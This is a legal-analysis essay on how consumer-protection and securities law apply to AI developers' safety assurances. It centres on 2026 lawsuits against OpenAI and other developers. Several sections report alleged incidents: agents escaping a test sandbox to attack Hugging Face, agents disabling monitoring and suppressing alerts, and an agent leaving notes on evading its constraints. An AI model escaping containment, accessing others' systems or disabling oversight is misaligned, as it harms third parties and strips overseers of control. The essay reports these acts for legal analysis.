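The environmental group Earth Island Institute sued Coca-Cola in Washington, D.C., in 2021 over its statements about plastic. The company had published goals such as making all its packaging recyclable by 2025 and, by 2030, collecting a bottle or can for every one it sold. It had also made vaguer remarks about caring for the planet. Earth Island alleged that these statements gave a false picture of a company that was among the world's largest plastic polluters. The group could sue without having bought a Coca-Cola product because the District's consumer statute lets some non-profit groups sue in the public interest.

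A trial judge dismissed *Earth Island Institute v. Coca-Cola*, reasoning that the company's statements were aspirational, that they did not describe any particular product, and that a court could not combine separate remarks into a misleading impression. The D.C. Court of Appeals rejected all three arguments in August 2024 and sent the case back. It held that a stated goal can mislead reasonable consumers about what a company is doing or intends to do now, and that consumers may form an impression from many statements together. The court was deciding only whether the case could proceed and did not find that Coca-Cola had deceived anyone.

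A federal judge in California had taken a stricter view in *Barber v. Nestlé USA* (2015). Buyers of Nestlé's cat food alleged that some of the fish in it came from suppliers who used forced labour, and cited company documents that prohibited the practice. The judge read those documents as aspirational and held that, in context, no reasonable consumer would conclude from them that every supplier complied.

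The two rulings differ partly because they come from different courts applying different statutes, and partly because of their facts. Nestlé's documents set requirements for other companies and acknowledged that compliance was incomplete, which made it hard to read them as a guarantee. Earth Island alleged that Coca-Cola's goals misrepresented the company's own efforts. On that distinction, a developer that publishes a safety goal and says which parts it has not yet put into practice has a good defence. In Washington, D.C., calling the same goal "aspirational" would give much less protection to a developer with no plan, budget or staff for reaching it, at least if a claimant could obtain the records showing this.

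## The 2026 lawsuits over AI companies' safety statements

California is asking a court to apply these rules to assurances about work that customers never see. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that heads the organisation, and OpenAI Group PBC, its main for-profit company. The state alleges that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents left a test environment that should have contained them and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later.

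OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, so the dispute is mostly about what it had told people beforehand and whether it should have been running such tests.

### What OpenAI said about its testing

In the complaint's introduction, the state paraphrases OpenAI's assurances and says the company made them repeatedly. The last statement in the table comes from a later passage that the Associated Press reported.

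| OpenAI's statement | When | Conduct California sets against it | How California uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental testing ran under strict control and constant oversight | Before the attack | For weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources | False statement |
| OpenAI used appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring | Before the attack | It deliberately omitted or removed protections while training and experimenting | False statement |
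| Its sandboxes (closed-off test environments) were strong enough to stop models from breaking out | Before the attack | It kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models | False statement |
| AI could power cyberattacks | Over nearly a decade | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment | Proof of knowledge |
| It had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | After the attack, to the attorney general's office | It refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about | Evidence of the scale of the danger |
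| Agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | October 2026 | It is developing still more capable models | Evidence of continuing danger |

The state presents the first three statements as misleading descriptions, so it does not have to show that OpenAI was obliged to keep them. Its closest allegation to a broken promise is that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. An internal policy is not a promise to the public, but a company that breaks one will find it harder to defend its public statements about how careful it is.

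Whether software monitoring counts as constant oversight could well become an issue, because METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI could argue that such software was running throughout but failed to detect the escape. Records showing that someone had switched off a monitor would undercut that argument.

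One question about the second statement is whether it covered development or only released products. OpenAI says in its account of the July test that the agent ran without the production classifiers, the filters that stop released models from pursuing risky cyber activity. Testers may remove such filters to see what a model can do at its most dangerous. If OpenAI had promised safeguards only in its products, removing them in the laboratory would not contradict the promise, but California says that the assurances covered all of development.

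The warnings about cyberattacks show that OpenAI understood the general danger, but it is less clear whether they show that it should have expected this particular attack. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI called it "unprecedented". According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also called it "unprecedented", even though his company was the victim. KQED notes that researchers had warned for years that AI systems might behave in unintended ways, but a company cannot learn from a general warning that its own sandbox has a flaw. Evidence that OpenAI had seen its agents try to escape the sandbox would be much stronger.

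OpenAI's autumn disclosures can help the state argue that the danger continues, which a judge will consider before ordering changes, but they cannot prove what the company knew in July. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the number comes from OpenAI's own reports of lost control and does not represent 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

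OpenAI said the attack showed what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards", the Los Angeles Times reported, and a plaintiff would want to quote that phrase as an admission. OpenAI could reply that it was describing a danger to the world in general. A plaintiff would have more difficulty using OpenAI's later decision to strengthen its controls, because California's rules of evidence bar using later precautions to prove fault. Without that rule, companies would have a reason to leave a hazard unfixed until the trial was over.

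### Unfair competition and public nuisance

One of the state's two claims, brought under the UCL, covers both the allegedly misleading statements and OpenAI's alleged decision to let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. In one example reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI's models allegedly reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

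The second part of that claim does not depend on anything OpenAI said. Breaking into computers is a crime under California law, and the UCL's "unlawful" prong lets the state base a claim on a violation of another law. However, the state's computer crime statute generally applies to someone who accesses a system "knowingly". As far as the public record shows, no one at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, so the state would have to persuade a court that the company's knowledge of how its agents behave is enough.

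A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as the use of a road or clean water. California argues that unsafe testing threatens everyone who depends on a connected computer, and that this harm outweighs the social value of the tests. This claim does not require proof that OpenAI deceived anyone, so the company's statements matter mainly as evidence that it knew about the danger.

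California courts have been fairly open to nuisance claims against businesses. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeal court upheld liability against three companies for promoting lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was hazardous. Oklahoma's highest court was much more sceptical in 2021, when it rejected a nuisance claim over opioid marketing and warned against using nuisance law to regulate products. California's case over OpenAI's testing is also harder than *ConAgra* in one respect, because lead paint was already on the walls of identifiable houses, whereas most of the harm the state fears from the testing has yet to occur.

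The state is asking for injunctions, an order to end the nuisance, restitution, civil penalties and disgorgement (surrender of profits from the misconduct). An injunction could turn a vague assurance into a specific legal duty. For example, a judge who found that OpenAI had misled people about its monitoring could require continuous human monitoring of certain tests, and OpenAI would then be in contempt of court if that monitoring lapsed.

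When IBTimes UK reported on the case, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken California law or created a public nuisance. That leaves open whether the assurances were misleading, whether a developer is liable under the UCL for break-ins by its agents, and whether AI testing can be a public nuisance.

### How the number of violations drives the penalty

The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The UCL does not define a violation, so judges decide how to count them case by case. The table shows the maximum penalty under three ways of counting. The figure of 80 losses of control comes from OpenAI, and the table assumes that each one broke the law. The other two numbers are invented for illustration.

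| One violation for each | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public assurance | 10 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Misled California subscriber | 100,000 | $250 million | $500 million |

The first two totals would be small for a company that Florida says investors value at more than $850 billion. The third would be large even for OpenAI, though the totals differ only in the method of counting. To use the third method, the state would need to show that the statements reached subscribers, or were at least likely to mislead them. Counting break-ins would not require that proof, but there are far fewer of them. A large penalty therefore depends heavily on what OpenAI told its customers.

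California has won large sums in this way before. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about pelvic mesh implants, a state appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties. The trial judge had imposed $1,250, half the maximum, for each misleading communication, such as a brochure. The appeal court removed the penalties for sales conversations because the state had not proved what the salespeople said. In the OpenAI case, the same method of counting would produce much smaller penalties for a signed pledge that few customers read than for a sentence on a sign-up page.

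A judge can also set the amount well below the maximum. The statute directs courts to consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and how much the defendant can afford.

### Where SB 53 fits

SB 53 would seem to be the obvious law for this case. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it prohibits misleading statements about their compliance (Fortune, 2026). In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this.

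The title page of California's complaint cites the UCL and the Civil Code section that lets public officials act against a nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because a claim under the UCL's "unlawful" prong can rest on a statute that the title page does not name, and the state can ask to amend its complaint.

A prosecutor has good reasons to avoid relying on SB 53. The law concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face attack fell far below that threshold. A developer can violate its framework without causing a catastrophe, but the state would still have to connect the failed sandbox to a risk of that size. SB 53 also excuses a developer's misleading statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The UCL's "fraudulent" prong has no such exception,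 so the state can win under it even if everyone at OpenAI believed the company's statements.

Leaving out SB 53 also has disadvantages. Under the UCL alone, the state must show that OpenAI's framework misled people. SB 53 makes failing to follow the framework a violation in itself, whether or not any customer ever read it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Remedies under the two statutes can generally be combined. A complaint based only on deception would also leave open whether a developer must follow its published framework during internal tests.

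### OpenAI's reply and its possible defences

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press, "We take misalignment seriously." He complained that California had singled out the company, and said that OpenAI had commissioned and published an independent report, notified the affected organisations and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

A company can usually defend a general claim like that last sentence as puffery. His description of OpenAI's effort to understand the problem as "extensive and transparent" is easier to test, and the state rejects it. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a court agreed that OpenAI had withheld what it knew, the company's claim of transparency could count as another misleading statement.

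Being singled out is seldom a legal defence, since prosecutors can choose which cases to bring, but it may affect which precautions are judged to have been reasonable. If every leading developer has lost control of agents in tests, that supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is hard to solve, but it could equally support the state's claim that OpenAI should have expected a loss of control.

OpenAI is likely to argue that words such as "appropriate" and "robust" are puffery. That argument is much weaker for "constant oversight", and weaker still if OpenAI claimed that its sandboxes would stop a model from breaking out. A statement that it had designed the sandboxes to prevent breakouts would be safer for OpenAI, because it could be true even if the sandboxes failed.

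Good faith does not defeat the deception claim, but it could reduce the penalty. OpenAI can cite its reports and the safeguards it has added since July as evidence of good faith. It could also use them to argue that an injunction is unnecessary because it has already fixed the problem. The state will answer with the October disclosure about agents that disabled monitoring, and with a November research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

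OpenAI could also argue that nobody subscribed to ChatGPT because of how it tests unreleased models. The state only has to show that the assurances were likely to mislead the public, but a judge may doubt that most subscribers think about research sandboxes. Restitution is even harder to justify, because it normally returns money that customers lost through the deception, and these customers received a chatbot that worked as usual. Businesses that give OpenAI's agents access to their own networks would be more convincing victims, because the quality of the company's controls directly affects what they are buying.

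A First Amendment defence would have to overcome *Kasky v. Nike*, in which California's highest court treated a company's factual account of its own operations as commercial speech. The First Amendment protects OpenAI less against the nuisance claim because testing is conduct, not speech. California's anti-SLAPP law lets defendants seek early dismissal of suits that target protected speech, but OpenAI cannot use it because the law exempts enforcement actions by the attorney general.

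OpenAI would need a federal statute or a valid federal rule that conflicts with the case to argue that federal law pre-empts it. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws is neither. The argument would be strongest against an injunction that set detailed rules for testing models, which OpenAI could describe as one state regulating a national industry. It would be much weaker against the ban on misleading customers, which states have enforced for generations.

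### Florida and the claim that ChatGPT is safe

Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the Hugging Face attack, over the product itself. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental-controls page, as the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) notes. The complaint's first numbered paragraph reads, in full, "Not so." Because Florida is challenging marketing that OpenAI aimed at the public, it avoids much of California's difficulty in connecting the statements to consumers.

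Some of the statements that Florida cites are much easier to check than others. OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission", on a web page still up on 1 June 2026, is close to an aspiration. Altman promoted GPT-5 in August 2025 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", a boast that OpenAI could plausibly call puffery. But in a July 2025 blog post, the company wrote that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin" on realistic data science tasks. This claim is about measured results, so the company would need tests to support it.

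OpenAI's safety messages for families probably pose the greatest legal risk to the company. Florida cites a LinkedIn post about keeping teenagers "safe by default" and says such posts assure parents that the service is suitable for teenagers. A parent could reasonably read "safe by default" as a description of the product's settings, and consumer law treats health and safety claims as important to buyers.

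The state contrasts this marketing with ChatGPT's errors and the harm it has allegedly done, including encouraging suicide and helping mass shooters. It also alleges that the advertisements it describes omit any warning that ChatGPT can be wrong. Some of its evidence only loosely supports its claims. It cites an international study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content about 45% of the time, but the study covered several companies' chatbots, and getting the news wrong does not show that a service is unsafe for teenagers.

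An allegation about testing bears more directly on OpenAI's claims to put safety first. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state says that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for only one week and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It adds that the team that assessed catastrophic risks later described the process as "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". If the state can prove this, it will have evidence for its fraud claim that OpenAI's managers knew their public account was too favourable. Altman's alleged part in the decision also matters because Florida, unlike California, is suing him personally.

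Florida also cites a broken promise. When OpenAI announced itself in December 2015, it said it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The state says OpenAI kept to this until March 2019, when the nonprofit launched a company that could pay investors up to 100 times their investment. This helps Florida portray OpenAI as a company that drops its commitments when they become expensive, although probably few people subscribed to ChatGPT because of a statement from 2015.

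OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* describes the ten claims in the lawsuit. Four, brought under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, separately allege unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deceptive practices, and violations of the standards in COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy. The two strict-liability claims allege defective design and failure to warn. Only the fraud claim specifically targets OpenAI's safety statements, but the same statements can support the deceptive-practices claim, which does not require Florida to prove that OpenAI knew they were false.

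Florida's borrowing from COPPA resembles what California could do with SB 53. Florida says it is not enforcing the federal law itself and disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. OpenAI could still argue that COPPA pre-empts this part of the suit, because the act bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with its rules. The federal appeals court for the western states held in *Jones v. Google* (2023) that state claims survive if they require the same thing as COPPA, but its decisions do not bind Florida's courts.

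### The suits by eight states and the letter from fifteen attorneys general

At least eight states have sued over ChatGPT using a different theory of deception. They allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, according to the Associated Press. They also say that it pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on teenagers and vulnerable people. On that theory, the conversation itself is misleading, so a state might win without proving that anything in OpenAI's published policies is false. OpenAI's assurances about protecting children would then serve mainly as evidence that it knew children were at risk.

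On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from 14 other states, including Florida and Texas, wrote to Altman in response to the Hugging Face attack. They said that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, but did not name a particular statute or identify an earlier safety assurance as false. They quoted OpenAI's own description of the incident as evidence of what happened, and used press reports as evidence of what the company knew.

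Those reports describe the kind of specific warning that California would need to prove. In one, an agent left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. In others, earlier tests ran after someone or something had disconnected the monitoring systems, and employees struggled to keep up with the volume of data. These accounts are second-hand, and the letter asks OpenAI to preserve the records that could confirm or refute them.

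The request covers 11 categories of records, including OpenAI's policies for keeping evaluations safe, any concerns that staff raised about safeguards, and everything related to its public statements about the attack. With those records, an investigator could compare what OpenAI said with what its staff knew at the time. The attorneys general warned that OpenAI could face sanctions if they sued and it had failed to preserve the records. They also asked OpenAI to protect employees who report wrongdoing.

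Their final demand is harder to reconcile with the rest of AI safety policy. They told OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it can show that it can run them safely. But a frontier safety framework commits a developer to testing for dangerous abilities like these. A company that complied with the letter for long might be unable to run the tests it committed to before a release, unless it also stopped releasing capable models.

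The letter has no legal force, but Alabama, one of the 15 states, followed it with a subpoena, which OpenAI cannot ignore. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General accuses OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", although a subpoena only begins an investigation.

### The nonprofits' suit over warnings of catastrophe

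On 12 November, four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups brought a UCL case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including the July escape, an alleged attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then cites the executives' warnings about AI, which the groups say are true. They argue that companies must not be allowed to continue if they believe their products might kill everyone and have no realistic plan to prevent it.

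The groups quote leaders from all five companies:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in September 2025, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%.
- Elon Musk of SpaceX compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and in 2023 spoke of possible "civilization destruction".
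- Google DeepMind, in an April 2025 paper, described severe harms from human-level AI that could "permanently destroy humanity".
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote of the need to keep control of superintelligence "so it serves rather than endangers us".

The warnings help the groups because they are true, or at least sincere, so they cannot support a claim of deception as a false statement could in California's case. The groups would have to rely on the UCL's "unfair" or "unlawful" prong and use the warnings as evidence that the companies knew the risk and accepted it.

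The quotations differ in their value as evidence. Altman wrote his in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI announced its existence, so it is hard to treat as the company's admission. Musk made his remark in 2014, more than a decade before SpaceX had an AI business. Amodei was speaking as head of the company that the groups are suing, but a probability of disaster is an opinion about the future of a whole technology and does not establish that any particular test or product is unlawful. Zuckerberg's remark is weaker still, because he said that people should keep control of AI, a view most of the industry's critics would share.

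The First Amendment protects predictions and policy arguments of this kind more strongly than claims about a product, but it does not stop a court from considering them as evidence. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that the state may use a person's words to prove intent or motive. The companies can still argue that a ruling against them would discourage executives from voicing their fears. The public would then know less about the risks, and developers who had said nothing would fare better in court than those who had spoken frankly.

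The groups must also meet the UCL's requirement that private claimants have lost money or property, and none of them is suing as a disappointed subscriber. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending staff time and money to counter a practice that threatens its mission, but not by spending them on preparing the lawsuit. Groups that already campaign on AI safety would have to separate what they spent responding to these companies from what they would have spent anyway.

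If they clear that hurdle, a court would still have to decide whether to use a general business statute to halt work that Congress and the state legislature have allowed. California judges can decline a UCL claim that would draw them into complex economic policy, and they could readily do so here because the order would affect five of the world's leading developers.

The most recent statement in the groups' introduction is from a document Anthropic filed on 10 November for its planned share sale. Anthropic said that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. A company selling shares to the public must disclose material risks to investors, whereas an executive can choose whether to discuss such a danger in an interview.

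## Investors: safety statements under securities law

A shareholder who sues over a safety statement claims that the company misled people who were buying or selling its shares, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The shareholder does not have to show that the company endangered anyone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have faced this kind of liability for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, became subject to it when it listed its shares in June 2026, as did Anthropic in November.

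### What a fraud claim requires

Most investor suits rely on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule bans false statements of material fact, and half-truths, in connection with buying or selling securities. A private investor must prove a material misstatement or misleading omission, intent to deceive (scienter), a link to a purchase or sale, reliance on the statement, and a loss caused by the misstatement. Claims based on safety promises usually fail because the investor can't prove falsity, materiality or intent.

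Neither a broken promise nor silence is enough by itself to prove a statement false. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates Rule 10b-5(b)'s ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer can therefore stay silent about a failed safety test if it has never mentioned its tests, but not if it has claimed to pass them.

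Information is material if it would significantly alter the "total mix" available to a reasonable investor. Securities law has no equivalent of the FTC's presumption that safety claims are material. Investors' interests can also conflict with the public's. A developer that skips a promised test may reach the market sooner and earn more, so its shareholders have no loss to sue over unless something goes wrong or someone finds out.

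Intent is often the hardest element to prove. The investor must show that the speaker meant to mislead or was highly reckless. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires the complaint to state facts supporting a "strong inference" of that state of mind, normally before the investor has seen any internal documents. Under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

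A company's warnings to investors make it more believable that it missed its targets through over-optimism rather than fraud. In December 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit accusing Tesla and Elon Musk of overstating what the company's self-driving technology could do. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) reports that Tesla had told investors the technology was "highly complex" and constantly evolving. In the court's view, those warnings undermined the inference that Tesla had missed its deadlines fraudulently.

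Investors in widely traded shares can more easily show that they relied on a company's statement, because courts presume that public information affects the share price and that buyers rely on that price. The securities fraud rule also covers private companies such as OpenAI, but their investors must usually prove that the statement influenced their decision to invest.

### Safety statements that failed and safety statements that survived

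Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, had publicly promoted the company's code of conduct after an earlier spying scandal. He resigned in 2010 when an internal investigation found that he had broken the code, partly by filing inaccurate expense reports, and the share price fell. Investors argued that the code had misled them about Hurd. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a federal appeals court disagreed. It called such a code "inherently aspirational", because a code describes how people should behave and no reasonable investor takes it as a guarantee that everyone does. The court added that regulators expect listed companies to have these codes, so publishing one can hardly be a material assurance. A judge might take the same view of statements of values in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires developers to publish.

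Massey Energy, a coal company, also said that safety came first, and it cited as evidence an injury rate that it reported as better than the industry average. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people. Investors alleged that Massey had kept the reported rate down by leaving out injuries, and in 2012 a federal judge in West Virginia let their case proceed. Massey's new owner later settled for $265 million. Unlike the statements in Hewlett-Packard's code, Massey's injury rate could be checked against accident records. Massey's vaguer statements about safety were also harder to dismiss as puffery because it had offered the rate as proof of them.

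Saying that a company has a policy is also different from saying that it follows the policy. The health insurer Cigna told investors that it had "policies and procedures" for complying with the rules of Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. In 2016 regulators barred it from enrolling new customers in its Medicare plans because of serious failures. The appeals court in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) called the investors' suit "a creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud". Alongside its statements, Cigna had described how complicated the rules were, which the court said suggested "caution (rather than confidence)" about its compliance.

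BP told investors that its new safety management system governed every site and project. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP leased from a contractor, exploded and killed 11 people. Investors alleged that the system did not cover contractor-owned rigs. In rulings in 2012 and 2013, a federal judge in Houston dismissed claims based on BP's general commitments to safety but let investors pursue claims based on its statements about where the system applied.

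The mining company Vale assured investors that auditors had certified all its dams as stable and that it followed the "strictest international practices". In January 2019 its dam at Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed and killed 270 people. Investors sued, alleging that Vale had known the dam was unsafe, and a federal judge in Brooklyn allowed the suit to proceed in 2020. The SEC brought its own case in 2022, relying partly on Vale's sustainability reports, and Vale settled it the following year for $55.9 million.

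An AI developer that says it has a framework for severe risks is roughly in Cigna's position. If it says it ran every test in the framework before each release, it is in BP's position, because an investor can look for a release where it skipped a test. If it also says the model passed, the test results could contradict that claim too.

Investors whose case survives a motion to dismiss may still recover nothing. In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), an appeals court refused to let people who had bought BP shares before the spill sue as a class. The investors argued that BP had concealed how likely an accident was, but some might have bought even if they had known. The same problem would arise with AI, since many investors have read warnings of catastrophe and bought anyway.

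### Opinions and generic assurances

Companies often soften a safety claim with "we believe", but under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), a statement of opinion can still be false or misleading. The pharmacy company in that case had said it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. A statement of opinion can be false if the speaker does not hold the opinion or if the statement contains a false fact. It can also mislead by omission if investors would assume a basis for the opinion that the company lacked. The Court's example was a company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer.

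A developer that wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" without testing them would be in much the same position. It would also be at risk if its testers had told managers that the safeguards failed. But the Court said a company does not have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, and gave the example of a single junior lawyer's doubts, so one safety researcher's dissent would probably not make the developer's statement misleading.

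In August 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by investors who accused GitLab, a software company, of overstating what its AI features could do. The judge did so partly because GitLab had so often written "we believe", "we think" and "we feel". Pao and colleagues call such qualifiers an effective defensive tool. However, the investors' evidence was also weak, because the three former employees they cited could not name a feature that had underperformed. A plaintiff who could cite a company's failed safety evaluation would be better able to challenge statements qualified in this way.

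Investors who try to sue as a class over generic statements face a further obstacle, because the company can argue that the statements never affected the share price. Goldman Sachs had told investors that "our clients' interests always come first" and that it had extensive procedures for dealing with conflicts of interest. Its shares fell in 2010 after news that regulators had accused it of selling clients an investment that another client had helped to design and was betting against. Shareholders argued that the statements had kept an already inflated price from falling, not that they had raised it, and that the 2010 drop therefore measured the effect of the deception.

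The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that judges must consider how generic a statement is when deciding whether it affected a company's share price. If the statement was vague and the later news was specific, the news may move the price without correcting anything investors had relied on. An appeals court decertified the class of investors in that case in 2023, more than a decade after the case began. Suppose a developer says it is "committed to safety", and its shares fall when a newspaper reports that monitoring was switched off during a dangerous test. The developer would argue that investors reacted to the incident and its likely cost. If it had said that every test ran under constant monitoring, the report would directly contradict that statement.

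### A website for customers as a statement to investors

SolarWinds sold network software to companies and government agencies. From late 2017 its website carried a "Security Statement" meant to reassure customers. It described the company's controls, including strong password rules and limits on which employees could reach sensitive systems. In December 2020 the company disclosed that hackers, whom the US government linked to Russia, had hidden malicious code in an update that up to 18,000 customers installed. Its share price fell about 35% that month.

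The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The agency alleged that the company had given many employees administrator rights they did not need and had failed to enforce its own password rules, allowing the password "solarwinds123".

SolarWinds argued that the statement was not for investors. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan rejected that argument, because anyone could read the website and it formed part of the total mix of information about the company. Customers bought SolarWinds' products partly because they trusted its security, so investors had reason to care what it told customers about security. He held that the SEC had adequately alleged that the claims about access controls were misleading and that many were "flat falsehoods". He also found that the alleged gap between the statement and what Brown knew from internal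 reports supported an inference of intent.

He dismissed most of the rest of the case. He found that the company's blog posts, podcasts and press releases had praised its commitment to security in terms too general for an investor to rely on. He thought the claims about how SolarWinds first described the attack depended on hindsight, and he rejected the SEC's theory that poor cybersecurity violated the rules on internal accounting controls.

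The ruling means that shareholders can use an AI company's system card or its page for business customers to support a claim. The comparison is closest for a developer whose customers buy its products because of its safety record. A company with a large advertising business and a small AI division could argue that its safety page mattered little to its share price.

The SEC dropped the case before trial in November 2025 and cannot bring the same claims again. It said that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Lawyers can still cite the 2024 ruling, but it is one trial judge's decision and no appeal court has reviewed it. SolarWinds' shareholders had brought a separate suit, also based on the Security Statement. A federal judge in Texas allowed that suit to proceed in 2022, and the company settled it for $26 million.

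The SEC is still policing claims about AI. According to Pao and colleagues, one of its enforcement lawyers said in May 2025 that a new unit for cyber and emerging technologies would work on "rooting out the misuse" of AI, and the unit is looking at whether companies describe their technology accurately.

### The GM Cruise ruling

Private suits over AI are also increasing. The consultancy Cornerstone Research counted seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026). Many accuse a company of exaggerating what its AI can do. The suit closest to a case about safety involves Cruise, the self-driving taxi company that General Motors owned.

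In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Investors sued GM, Cruise and several executives for allegedly misleading the market about the technology and the accident. On 28 March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan dismissed part of the suit and let key claims proceed.

Cruise had described its cars as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4 autonomy". The judge dismissed the claim about "fully driverless" because reasonable investors would take the phrase to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. The claim about Level 4, a category defined by the engineering body SAE, survived. Pao has co-written two articles that explain this result differently. In January, Pao and colleagues attributed it to the difficulty of judging, so early in the case, whether the cars met the technical criteria. In June, Pao and colleagues emphasised that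 the definition gave the court a benchmark.

If the judge was only postponing a technical question until experts could testify, Cruise might still win on it. But if the definition itself made the statement testable, any AI developer that uses a defined term commits itself to the definition. Although AI has no equivalent of the SAE scale and developers mostly write their own risk levels, a court could still hold a developer to its published meaning of "High", at least until the developer changed it.

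The claims about the accident are probably more relevant to AI than the ones about autonomy. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. The full account became public only after California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit. The judge compared the regulatory record with Cruise's public statements and found enough discrepancies for investors to allege both falsity and intent. In a separate criminal case in November 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

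Statements made just after an accident are risky because staff may already know more than the company is saying. In 2012, for example, BP agreed to pay $525 million to settle SEC charges that it had understated how fast oil was leaking from its well. An AI developer whose agents have escaped a test will want to reassure the market quickly, often before it has finished reading the logs. If the developer has checked for evidence of harm to customer data and found none, "we have no evidence that customer data was affected" is a safer statement than "no customer data was affected".

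### What changes in a public offering

When a company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement with the SEC. The main part is the prospectus, which tells buyers about the business and its risks. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable if, when the registration statement took effect, it misstated a material fact or omitted one that the law required or that was needed to keep the statement from being misleading. The Supreme Court has described this liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

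| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any public statement likely to reach investors | The registration statement |
| Intent | The investor must prove intent or recklessness | The investor need not prove it |
| Reliance | Required, but presumed for widely traded shares | Usually not required |
| Cause of the loss | The investor must prove that the misstatement caused it | The company must prove that something else caused it |
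| Buyers who can sue | Anyone who bought because of the misstatement or at a price it distorted | Buyers who can trace their shares to that registration statement |

Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can escape liability by proving that they investigated properly and had reason to believe the document was accurate. The company has no such defence. The materiality requirement and the puffery defence still apply, and *Omnicare*, a Section 11 case, protects honest opinions with a reasonable basis.

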